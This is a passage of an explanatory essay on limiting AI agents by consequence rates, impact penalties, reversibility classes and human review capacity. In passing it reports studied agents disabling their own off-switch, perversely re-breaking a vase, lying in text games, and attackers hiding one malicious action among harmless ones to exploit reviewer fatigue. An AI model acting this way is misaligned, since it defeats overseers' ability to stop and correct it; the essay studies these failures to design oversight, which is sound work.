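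But the proposed cap has a different purpose from a limit on ordinary agents. It equals the full theoretical speed of about 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that many AI companies used in 2024. It would allow about six million copies of the shop's agent to run at once, counting only the computation they use for writing. A much lower cap would be harder to enforce from outside, because a data centre runs many customers' agents on the same chips. An inspector could measure the total computation from the electricity supply, but would need the operator's records to know how much each agent had used.

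The main objection is that the same amount of computation can have vastly different effects. In the log, 84% of the tokens come before file reads and test runs, which need no repair. The 500 tokens before the overwriting script are a third of one percent of the total but lead to three-quarters of the possible repair. By contrast, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that agents in a benchmark called Vending-Bench use over 20 million tokens on simple decisions.

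Developers also get more from each unit of computation as they find more efficient methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a fixed training cap would permit the equivalent of 64 times as much computation after four years. The computation needed to run a model may not fall at the same rate, but a fixed operating cap has the same weakness, so regulators would have to keep lowering it to keep its effect constant.

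A tight limit on tokens could even make a single agent's work riskier, by discouraging it from checking before it acts. If the shop's agent spent 5,000 tokens checking the script before running it, it would use ten times as much of its allowance as it would by running the script unchecked.

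## Fourth view: measure consequences per hour

On the fourth view, each action should count against the agent's allowance according to how much it could leave for people to repair. Checking a script before running it changes nothing, so it should use none of the allowance, however many tokens it takes, while running the script should use a lot.

The weight used here is the time needed to undo each action, in person-minutes, taken from the one-hour log. The consequence rate is the total undo time for the agent's actions divided by the total time the actions took. For the log, this is the 5.5 person-minutes of possible repair per minute worked out earlier. If everything the agent did was wrong, five people repairing it without a break would still fall behind. The script that overwrites the customer records accounts for 76% of the total undo time.

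This rate separates cases that the other measures treat alike. An agent that only reads files for 40 minutes has a consequence rate of zero, while one that runs the script at some point in those 40 minutes has a rate of at least 6.25. If the model writes twice as fast, the shop's rate rises from 5.5 to 7.3. Five copies of the agent working in parallel at the original speed would raise it to 27.5. Failed work counts in full toward the rate, although it adds nothing to a speed-up.

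Like the log's total, this rate doesn't predict how much repair will be needed. If each action had a 1% chance of being wrong, repairs would average only 3.3 person-minutes an hour. But the shopkeeper can't calculate that average without knowing the error rate, and errors tend to cluster. An agent that has misunderstood its job may get everything wrong in the same hour.

### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

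Researchers tried to measure consequences formally before agents built on language models came into use. They worked with simulated agents that learn from rewards, and wanted a penalty for side effects that nobody had thought to list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that has to cross a room quickly and would break a vase by taking the shortest path. At each step, their agent receives

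task reward − β × d,

where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline state, and β (beta) sets how much that matters. With a suitable β, an agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the omelette is worth the penalty. Saving a second on the way across a room isn't worth a vase.

The simplest choice for d is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But then breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred, since there is no way back from either. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all the states the agent might have reached:

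d = (1/|S|) × Σ over s of max[ R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 ]

Here |S| is the number of possible states, and R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x. In the simplest version, this is the probability that the agent ever gets from x to s if it tries its best. Another version also gives less credit for states that take longer to reach. Taking the maximum with zero means only losses of reachability count.

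Suppose a database holds two records, and the agent can delete records but not restore them. There are four possible states: both records present, only the first, only the second, or neither. From the full database, the agent can reach all four. After deleting one record, it can no longer reach two of them, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. After deleting both, it can no longer reach three, so the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75.

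Deleting k records leaves a fraction 2^(−k) of the database's states reachable, so the penalty is 1 − 2^(−k). In a larger database, the formula therefore barely distinguishes ten deletions, which score 0.999, from 5,000. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, with the weights perhaps learned from human feedback. That could fix the problem, but it would bring back some of the human judgement that the formula was supposed to replace.

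### Counting changes in what an agent could achieve

Attainable utility preservation uses goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals that it isn't asked to pursue. Qᵢ(s,a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn on extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

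penalty(s,a) = Σ over i of | Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅) |

and the agent maximises

R(s,a) − λ × penalty(s,a) ÷ Σ over i of Qᵢ(s,∅).

R is the reward for the agent's real task, and λ (lambda) sets how cautious the agent should be. The division makes the result independent of the units of the extra goals.

For the database, the designer could add one goal per record, such as "keep record 17". Deleting k of n records then makes k of the n goals unattainable, so the scaled penalty is k/n. The penalty is 0.0002 for deleting one of 5,000 records and 1 for deleting all of them, which fits the damage much better than relative reachability does.

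That result depends on choosing goals that match what people care about. Turner and colleagues found, however, that random goals worked surprisingly well in small grid worlds, where an agent moves one square at a time, and that five were enough to prevent a side effect. They take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase and decrease together. Nobody has shown that this would carry over to a shop's mail and customer records.

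The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that people are about to switch off can increase its ability to pursue almost any goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues found that some agents penalised only for losses did disable the switch. But penalising gains also gives the agent less reason to make useful changes.

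### Choosing the baseline

Both measures compare the world with a baseline, and a poor choice of baseline can make an agent behave strangely.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

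Comparing with a world where the agent never acted solves that problem but creates another. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the comparison world the vase is broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks.

Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which avoids both kinds of behaviour. But comparing only the next step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the vase being on the belt.

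A remedy is to simulate the agent doing nothing from then on, once from the state its action produced and once from the baseline. Without this simulation, Turner and colleagues' agent failed a test in which it could disable its own off-switch. With their usual settings, the penalty for disabling the switch was 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would have given 250. The penalty was low because they calculated it as if an agent that did nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step.

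Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. If the penalty is measured against doing nothing, an agent driving the car would get no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

The biggest practical obstacle is size, because exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states. The two-record database has 16 pairs, but one with 5,000 records has 2^10,000. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure isn't workable beyond grid worlds.

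### Impact measures for language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps Turner and colleagues' penalty but replaces the calculations that don't scale with scores from other models. Each overseer model scores a proposed action and a cautious fallback action. The penalty is the difference between these two scores, added up across the overseers. The agent chooses the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.

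They also adjust λ after each action by adding η × (loss − α), where the loss is how bad the outcome was, α (alpha) is the average loss people will accept, and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. The agent therefore becomes more cautious after a bad outcome and less cautious after a run of good ones.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often do better by lying, stealing or hurting someone. The results below are from one game, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting.

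| Setting | Avoidable ethical violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to the targets. The rewards are uncertain by about 7 to 13 points, so the slightly higher reward at the 15% target doesn't show that the penalty improved play. The method also loses some of the original meaning, because an overseer's opinion of an action doesn't measure what the agent can still do afterwards.

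*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the idea of reachability. Before an agent makes a change, the software looks for a series of tool calls that would reverse it. It scores each reversing step from 0 to 1 and blocks the change if the lowest score is below 0.8. A person has to write down in advance how to reverse each tool's effects and what would be lost in doing so.

They tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the two that had scored highest without the software got worse. These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the software prevented. The lowest-step rule would be a poor way to weight actions in a rate, since an irreversible change scores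 zero whether it affects one customer or 5,000.

Empowerment is a related measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes a way to estimate it from records of agents' text. But an agent can do damage without changing its empowerment. Krakovna and colleagues note that it could destroy the sushi and put a vase in its place, losing one possibility and gaining another. Turner and colleagues add that the measure depends too much on how the agent's actions are encoded. A count of tool calls has a similar problem, because it depends on how the agent groups its work.

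### Practical weights

#### Ratings by a model

Anthropic's study of autonomy provides the largest set of ratings. In it, Claude rated 998,481 tool calls for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy scale runs from following explicit instructions to operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

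| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |

About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. If the same share held, an agent making 300 calls an hour would make one such call every 25 minutes on average.

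These figures are rough. Claude rated the calls, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the data. Claude saw each call with the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point, but Anthropic couldn't reliably link calls into whole sessions or see much of its customers' wider systems. The ratings don't separate real actions from tests, so some of the trades may have been simulated, and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest calls were security tests. The sample covers one company's customers over a few months and gives extra weight to jobs that take many calls, such as programming, so the share of irreversible actions could be quite different in other work.

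The risk scores also can't be added up to give a rate. If each of the shop's 240 file reads scored 1, they would total 240, while the script that overwrites 5,000 records could score at most 10. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, so they are more useful for deciding which actions need approval than for measuring a rate.

#### Classes of reversibility

Another approach is to sort tools into classes in advance. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label each tool pure, read, write or destructive. A pure tool only calculates something from its inputs, and a write tool makes changes that someone can correct later. Sending an email is destructive because people will have read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox.

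Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and apply them to 536 tools that agents can use.

| Class | Meaning | Share of tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | 62.1% | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 5.8% | Act, then tell someone |
| R2 | The agent can make up for the effect at a limited, known cost | 3.4% | Ask, or use an approved budget |
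| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 7.3% | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse it or make up for it | 21.5% | Never act alone |

A call's class can depend on its details and the environment it runs in, as well as on the tool. In tests, for example, reopening a closed browser tab restored text typed into a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

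Classes and undo costs can rank the same actions differently, because a class depends on whether full recovery is possible, while an undo cost measures how much of somebody's time the recovery would take. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended message to an outsider in R4, so the shop's agent would need approval for all six emails, whose undo costs total 60 person-minutes. If the shop had a confirmed backup that the agent could restore, and nobody outside had seen the changes, the script could count as R1 and run without approval, even though its undo cost in the log is 250 person-minutes.

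#### Limits on money

Money is easier to use as a weight because the amount is usually known in advance. Banks commonly cap how much a customer can spend on a card in a day. A $500 cap allows one purchase of $500 or a hundred of $5, and the bank can check the day's total against the cap before approving each payment.

Brokers in the United States must do something similar for orders to buy and sell shares. Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the country's financial markets regulator, requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The controls must also catch orders that are too large, singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct control of these checks, review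 them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them.

A credit threshold resembles a cap on undo cost because it limits the amount at stake without predicting whether a trade will lose money. It works only if brokers set it sensibly, and the rule was already in force when Knight Capital suffered its 2012 trading loss, covered later. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists common failings on its *Market Access Rule* page. Some firms chose unreasonable thresholds, or had no adequate procedure for lowering a threshold again after raising it temporarily. Others relied on several separate controls without considering them together, which leaves the same loophole as giving each agent its own bucket without having one for the group.

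### Doing the most work within a limit

With weights chosen, the limit becomes a problem in the mathematics of semi-Markov processes. Each decision has an expected reward r, an expected undo cost u and an expected holding time τ. The agent should choose its actions to

maximise (average r ÷ average τ), subject to (average u ÷ average τ) ≤ c,

where c is the highest consequence rate that people will accept.

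Suppose the shop's agent repeatedly updates batches of customer records, and each batch would take a person 50 minutes. It can use a quick method or a careful one that saves a copy of the records first.

| Method | Time | Undo cost (person-minutes) | Work per minute | Consequence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 min | 60 | 5 | 6 |
| Careful | 20 min | 20 | 2.5 | 1 |

Let the limit c be 3.5. Always using the quick method exceeds the limit, and always using the careful one leaves most of it unused.

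One way to solve such problems is to put a price λ on each person-minute of undo cost and let the agent maximise work minus the price. The average-reward equation from earlier then becomes

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) − λ·u(s,a) − g·τ(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ],

where g is now the best long-run rate after paying for consequences. At a price of 0.5, the quick method earns 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 a minute and the careful one earns 2.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. At any lower price the agent always prefers the quick method, and at any higher price the careful one. No price makes a single method use exactly the permitted amount.

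The best policy is therefore to mix the two methods. If the agent chooses the quick method with probability 2/3, an average batch takes 13.3 minutes and has an undo cost of 46.7 person-minutes, so the rate is exactly 3.5. The agent does 3.75 human-minutes of work per minute, 50% more than with the careful method alone. It chooses the quick method twice as often but spends equal time on each.

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied the version of this problem in which every step takes the same time. *Constrained Semi-Markov decision processes with average rewards* (1994) covers steps of varying length and shows how to find the best policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a total under several limits. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that,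 when all steps take the same time, an agent with K limits never needs to randomise in more than K states.

The same paper shows that with a single limit, alternating in a fixed order can work as well as choosing at random. The shop's agent could repeat a cycle of two quick batches and one careful one. This is better for the people watching, because no hour would contain more than 260 person-minutes of possible repair. If the agent chose at random, there would be a 9% chance of six quick batches in a row, which would put 360 person-minutes into one hour.

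Irreversible actions are a problem here too. The results for policies that randomise at each decision assume that the agent can't get permanently stuck in different parts of the process depending on what it does. Without that assumption, the best policy may have to choose a plan at random at the start and follow it forever. Half of all shops might then get a reckless agent and half a careful one. The average across shops would meet the limit, but the shops with reckless agents could still exceed it.

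The operator of a real agent doesn't know the right price in advance, but can find one by trial using Overman and Bayati's adjustment. For a limit per minute, the operator would raise the price whenever an action's undo cost exceeded c × τ, the amount allowed for the time the action took, and lower it otherwise. However, the agent may have to break the limit before the price rises enough to stop it.

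Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, used a simulated town to compare penalizing safety violations with a more direct approach. Their agent chose whole stretches of road and learned the probability of finishing each one safely, which made it less likely to choose the dangerous ones. On the larger map, it committed 83% fewer violations during training than an agent that was penalized for them. It started with correct rules about which single steps were dangerous, which a shop's agent might not have.

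### Objections

#### The weights are a matter of judgement

Someone has to estimate how much time a wrong email takes up, and one person might say ten person-minutes while another says thirty. Raters can disagree even when they only have to choose among five broad classes. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with help from an AI system and rated 148. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft ratings, and 67 were higher. Some of the differences depended on whether an outsider might notice a change and who could repair it.

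Most of the weights don't have to be precise. If a wrong edit took ten times as long to fix as the log assumes, the shop's consequence rate would rise only from 5.5 to 6.1. Doubling the time assumed for undoing the script would instead raise the rate to 9.7, so the shopkeeper should concentrate on the few largest weights. The shopkeeper could replace some of the guesses with measurements from a practice run, such as restoring a copy of the customer records from a backup and timing it.

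#### The rater can be wrong

When a model assigns the weights, a single mistake can greatly change the measured consequence rate. If the model rates the script as an ordinary edit, the rate falls from 5.5 to 1.3, even though the other 299 calls are rated correctly. The AI system in Waghmare and Sufi's review made a similar mistake. It put a browser search tool in the "no effect" class because it overlooked an option for naming an output file.

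A partial answer is to use fixed rules for familiar tools, give unfamiliar ones the highest weight, and let a model raise a weight but never lower it. Labels from the tools' makers aren't a safe substitute. Waghmare and Sufi could compare such labels with their own ratings for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. These measures don't help when the rules fail to cover something that the model also misses.

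#### Effects can arrive late

A customer may act on a wrong email a week after receiving it. The agent's operator can apply the limit without waiting for the outcome by counting the estimated undo cost when the agent sends the email and correcting the estimate later.

Learning the right price from outcomes is much slower. Overman and Bayati prove that if feedback arrives up to D actions late, the average loss after t actions can exceed its target by an extra D ÷ (t + 1). At five actions a minute, a week's delay is 50,400 actions. The agent would have to run nonstop for almost two years before that extra term fell to 0.01, where 1 is the worst possible loss.

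An action can also become harder to undo during the delay. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased any work a colleague had added since the agent's edit. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work if it was in a different paragraph, but a person had to resolve changes to the same line.

#### Harmless actions can combine

Reading a customer's address takes no time to undo, and sending a short message might take ten person-minutes to undo. If the message gives the address to a stranger, the harm is much greater than the sum of the two undo times.

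Waghmare and Sufi's software deals with one such combination. Once an agent has read data, the software requires approval for anything that could send data out, except to approved destinations. They applied this rule to records of earlier runs, some of which contained attacks on the agent. The rule would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on reading and writing. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. The whole improvement came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. Someone has to foresee each dangerous combination, and there is no general method for finding them all.

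Even reading can have consequences. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies tasks in which looking at something irreversibly rules out a change the agent needs to make later.

#### Some losses have no repair

Some harms can't be undone with any number of person-minutes, such as deleting the only copy of a database, leaking a medical record to a stranger or seriously injuring someone. If such a harm counts as infinitely many person-minutes, any chance of it exceeds every limit, and the agent can do almost nothing. If it counts as a large finite number, someone has to decide how many wrong emails are as bad as one leaked medical record, and an agent with enough unused allowance could then leak the record without exceeding the limit.

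This objection has no good reply within a system of rates. Overman and Bayati say their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and should be used alongside checks on individual actions. For a company like PocketOS, that would mean denying the agent permission to delete the backups, however low its consequence rate had been that day.

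## Can the people in charge keep up?

A rule that stops an agent from deleting backups needs no human attention once it is in place. But many other actions are too useful to forbid and too risky to leave unchecked, so people have to check them, and each person can check only a limited number per hour.

The four views disagree about whether that should set the limit. If a limit exists so that people can notice a problem and stop it, the right speed depends on how many people are watching and how fast they work. The same agent could then work faster in a company with ten reviewers than in a shop with one. The second view's time limits follow this reasoning. A cap on computation doesn't depend on the reviewers, and neither does a consequence rate based only on how much repair a shop can afford. The advantage of such limits is that they still hold when nobody is paying attention.

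### How a backlog builds up

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer. Requests arrive at random at an average rate λ (here an arrival rate, not a price), and the reviewer handles them one at a time at an average rate μ (mu). The time each review takes also varies at random. If λ is less than μ, the mean time from a request's arrival to the end of its review is

1 ÷ (μ − λ).

If λ is equal to μ or greater, the backlog keeps growing.

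Suppose the shopkeeper hires a reviewer who needs 20 seconds to check a tool call. Checking all 300 calls in the one-hour log would take 100 minutes. The reviewer can check only 180 calls an hour, so the backlog grows by 120 calls every hour. After eight hours at this rate, 960 calls are waiting, which is more than five hours of work.

The reviewer could instead check only the 48 calls an hour that change something and spend a minute on each. That takes 48 minutes an hour, or 80% of one person's time. With λ at 48 an hour and μ at 60, the mean delay is 1 ÷ (60 − 48) hours, or five minutes, four of which are spent waiting for the review to start. About one call in 20 is delayed by more than 15 minutes.

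| What the reviewer checks | Checks per hour | Time each | Share of reviewer's time | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call, one agent | 300 | 20 s | 167% | Keeps growing |
| The 48 changes, one agent | 48 | 60 s | 80% | 5 min |
| The 8 weightiest, one agent | 8 | 60 s | 13% | 1.2 min |
| The 8 weightiest, six agents | 48 | 60 s | 80% | 5 min |

The six emails, the script and the deployment are the eight actions with the highest weights. They account for 326 of the log's 330 person-minutes of possible repair, so one person can skip the 40 edits with little loss and cover six agents. This is a strong practical argument for weighing actions by their consequences, even if the weights are rough.

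Delays rise steeply as the reviewer runs out of spare time. At 54 requests an hour the mean delay is 10 minutes, and at 57 it is 20. If the model writes twice as fast, the 48 changes arrive in 45 minutes, a rate of 64 an hour, and a reviewer who was busy 80% of the time never catches up. Real requests also tend to come in bursts, which makes the delays longer than the formula predicts.

The formula assumes that requests keep coming however long the queue gets, which fits an agent that keeps working while someone reviews what it has already done. An agent that has to wait for approval can't build up a backlog. If an attentive reviewer took a minute over each of its 48 requests, its hour of work would take 108 minutes. For six such agents with eight requests each, a standard extension of the model gives a mean delay of about 1.9 minutes per request, so each agent's hour of work would take about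 75 minutes. Requiring approval therefore limits the agent to the reviewer's pace, but the reviewer can speed up by reading less carefully.

### Tired reviewers

In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article from the makers of Cursor, Gomes and McPeak describe how people stop reading permission prompts properly after seeing enough of them. The queue formula leaves this out because it treats the last review of the day as equal to the first.

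Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewer fatigue. Turan wrote 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them ambiguous or disguised, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. An automatic guard, combining fixed rules and a language model, scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. The guard let actions below a threshold go ahead and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer, so a lower threshold gave the reviewer more actions to check.

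The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on n, the number of actions reviewed so far:

chance of catching it = max[ 0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C) ]

C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every problem in the first C reviews. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching a problem by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

| Capacity C | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all go to review |
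|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending everything to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds. Turan says this result depends entirely on the assumed formula. If the reviewer never tired, sending everything would catch every dangerous action. The 64% isn't a useful target for other agents either. Two-thirds of these actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, while only 16% of the calls in the shop's log change anything.

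Suppose the script in the log is wrong, it comes at a random point among the reviews, and the reviewer starts fresh with a capacity of 25. The same formula gives a 68% chance of missing it if the reviewer checks all 300 calls, 11.5% if they check the 48 changes, and zero if they check only the eight most consequential actions. If one reviewer covers six agents this way, the number of checks rises to 48 and the chance of missing the script returns to 11.5%.

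The formula has a more specific flaw when used to set a speed limit. It includes the number of reviews but not the time between them, so it treats a reviewer as equally tired after 65 reviews in a month or 65 in an hour. At eight reviews an hour, the 64th would come at the end of an eight-hour day, when the formula would give the reviewer only a 22% chance of catching a problem. That seems far too low for someone who has had several minutes' rest between reviews. An hourly limit would need a formula that accounts for recovery during rest.

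An attacker could also exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent only 26% resisted the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. This result relies on the same assumed fatigue, so it is not a separate finding.

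Turan also had a language model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious one labeled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers did, but some apparent mistakes by tired reviewers could be ordinary differences of opinion.

### Six agent hours for each human hour

The best data on how much work agents give their overseers comes from inside Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents in employees' interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. *The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) explains that the study compared the agents' running time with an assumed 40-hour week for each employee, leaving out waits longer than 30 minutes. The six hours may therefore include shorter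 waits.

*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents still spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. At that ratio, the shop agent's hour of work would stretch over five hours.

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck on agents' output. But a wait could mean either that a worried employee is reading carefully or that the agent has finished and its user is away. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent isn't a problem for someone trying to limit harm, and the 80% figure shows that people's availability already slows these agents down a great deal. It also shows why a company might want to remove that limit. One employee described an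 "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible.

The study also estimated how long people would need to read everything their agents write, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token. For non-technical staff overall, reading it all would take about half the working week. Hochstein gives the figures by department.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
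|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has 168 hours, so an engineer could not read it all even without sleeping. At the same reading rate, the 150,000 tokens in the one-hour log would take seven and a half hours to read.

Nobody needs to read the whole log, just as a manager doesn't read every email the staff send. Checking the eight most important actions takes eight minutes. But someone has to find those eight, and the agents are little help. One engineer compared them to children who announce an unopened juice box as urgently as a bleeding finger. If the reviewer of all 48 changes always took the eight most important first, those eight would wait an average of 1.9 minutes instead of five, while the other 40 would wait only slightly longer than before, at 5.6.

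To help with this sorting, Anthropic's employees have built agents that rank other agents' requests and agents that check other agents' work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Such tools let one person run more agents, but the person then depends on the ranking agent to pass on the right requests.

### Losing the ability to oversee

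Fatigue wears off after a night's sleep, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents also slowly wears away the skills that supervision requires.

The argument starts from an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when something goes wrong. A developer who no longer writes code gradually gets worse at spotting bad code, and new staff may never learn to spot it. The agent also produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can follow, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

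Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse, even if no developer intends it. Companies often treat people's approval as a sign that a model did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will lead models to produce more output like that, and later reviewers will find it even easier to approve without thinking.

If they are right, the reviewer's capacity in the queue calculation changes over time. A shop that set a limit to match its reviewer's current speed and accuracy could find a year later that the limit was too high, even though the agent hadn't changed. The reviewer might even have become faster, which would look like an improvement.

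Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Operators of other automated systems do lose skill and attention, and developers report the same with agents. The evidence on AI use includes a study of brain activity in people writing essays, which is a very different task from reviewing an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the training loop could occur.

They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for someone to judge, they point out, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to authorise actions well. They also respond to people who expect better explanations to solve the problem, arguing that an explanation is one more thing to read and can itself be wrong.

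Some of their remedies would reduce the load, such as reviewing a batch of related changes together. Others would protect the reviewer, such as enforced breaks, shifts and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses them needs a rest or a slower agent. The shopkeeper could use this test to measure whether the reviews are working, which no queue formula can do.

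### A speed limit from the response delay

Engineers who design robots to work beside people already derive a speed limit from a response delay. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, now incorporated into the robot safety standard ISO 10218, gives a formula for the distance a moving robot must keep from a person so that it can stop before touching them. In simplified form, it is

distance = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + braking distance + margin.

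Here v_h is the person's walking speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to detect the person and react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. The margin covers errors in measuring positions and how far an arm can reach past a sensor before the sensor detects it.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the robot moves at 1 metre a second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot stops in another 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the required distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres. If the workplace has only 1.3 metres to spare, the robot's speed limit is 1 metre a second. If the system took 0.2 seconds to react instead of 0.1, and the robot still needed 0.4 seconds to stop, the limit would drop by about two-thirds, to 0.35 metres a second.

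For an agent, possible repair takes the place of distance, and the consequence rate takes the place of speed:

harm before a stop ≤ rate × response delay + largest single action.

This follows from the bucket limit of b + r·t, measured here in person-minutes instead of actions. The maximum credit, b, must be at least the size of the largest action, or the agent could never take that action. Setting b to that size and t to the response delay gives the inequality.

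The rate must be a limit that a program enforces, because the agent can exceed its past average. With the log's average of 5.5 person-minutes per minute and a two-minute delay, the inequality gives 11 + 250 = 261. The total could reach 310 if the agent ran the script and sent all six emails within a minute.

The response delay starts when the agent takes its first wrong action, not when someone sees an alert. It includes any time in the review queue and the time it takes to reach a working control, which matters in the deleted-inbox incident in the next section.

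Suppose the shopkeeper will accept at most 60 person-minutes of harm before the agent is stopped. The script alone could cause 250, so no rate limit can keep the harm within 60, and the shopkeeper has to approve the script in advance. The largest remaining action is the deployment, which could cause 16. The highest rate allowed is then (60 − 16) ÷ response delay.

| Response delay | Highest rate (person-minutes per minute) |
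|---|---|
| 1 min | 44 |
| 5 min | 8.8 |
| 15 min | 2.9 |
| 40 min | 1.1 |

Without the script, the log averages about 1.3. An agent whose reviewer responds within 15 minutes could therefore do its usual work, but it would have to spread out its emails. If the shopkeeper looks only every 40 minutes, the agent has to slow down a little.

The script could also run in ten batches of 500 records, and each batch would take 25 person-minutes to undo. With a five-minute response delay, the limit would be (60 − 25) ÷ 5 = 7 person-minutes of undo work per minute, so the last batch would start after 32 minutes. The original script took three seconds, but the slower version gives someone time to notice if the first batch went wrong.

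The comparison with robots fails for large actions because slowing an agent down doesn't shrink its largest action, whereas a slower robot needs less room to stop. Like any rate limit, the inequality also doesn't help with irreparable losses, so a person or a fixed rule has to decide in advance whether to allow actions that could cause them.

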